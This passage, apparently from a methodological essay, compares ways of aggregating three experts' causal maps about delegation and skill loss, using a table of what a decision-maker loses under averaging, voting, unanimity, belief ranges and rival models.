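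A range covers only the maps the analyst kept. If all three experts overlooked an important cause, the true probability could lie well outside the range. The analyst could look for more rival maps in a catalogue of the mechanisms each side of a debate proposes, but testing every one would make the ranges wide and the results hard to use. The analyst needs to keep only one map from each group of maps that rank the policies the same way, plus any map that predicts a much worse outcome.

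### What a decision-maker loses

Applied to A, B and C, the methods lead to different losses:

| Method | Result | What the decision-maker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Default average | A rise in delegation lasts, and both policies reduce delegation | C's expectation of recovery |
| Average with zeros | A rise in delegation fades, and both policies reduce delegation | A's and B's warning that it will last |
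| Majority vote | A's map | B's case for limits on providers |
| Unanimity | No links | Every causal belief on the maps |
| Merging compatible models | Three separate models with weights | A single map |
| Belief and plausibility | A range for each link | How the links work together in loops |
| Rival models | A range for each policy | A single recommendation |

Averaging is reasonable when the experts are estimating the same measurable quantity, such as how quickly people lose a skill they no longer practise, and their errors are independent. Schuerkamp and colleagues draw a similar distinction between physical systems, where merging maps should reduce error, and social ones, where the maps also express people's perspectives. Averaging does not suit the dispute between A and C, who disagree about whether an effect is positive or negative.

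Averages and votes also hide the disagreements they remove. If a minister receives only the default average, nothing on the map shows that C expected delegation to raise skill, so the minister has no reason to ask for a trial of that link. Three rival maps would show that the link is disputed and that there is no agreed recommendation.
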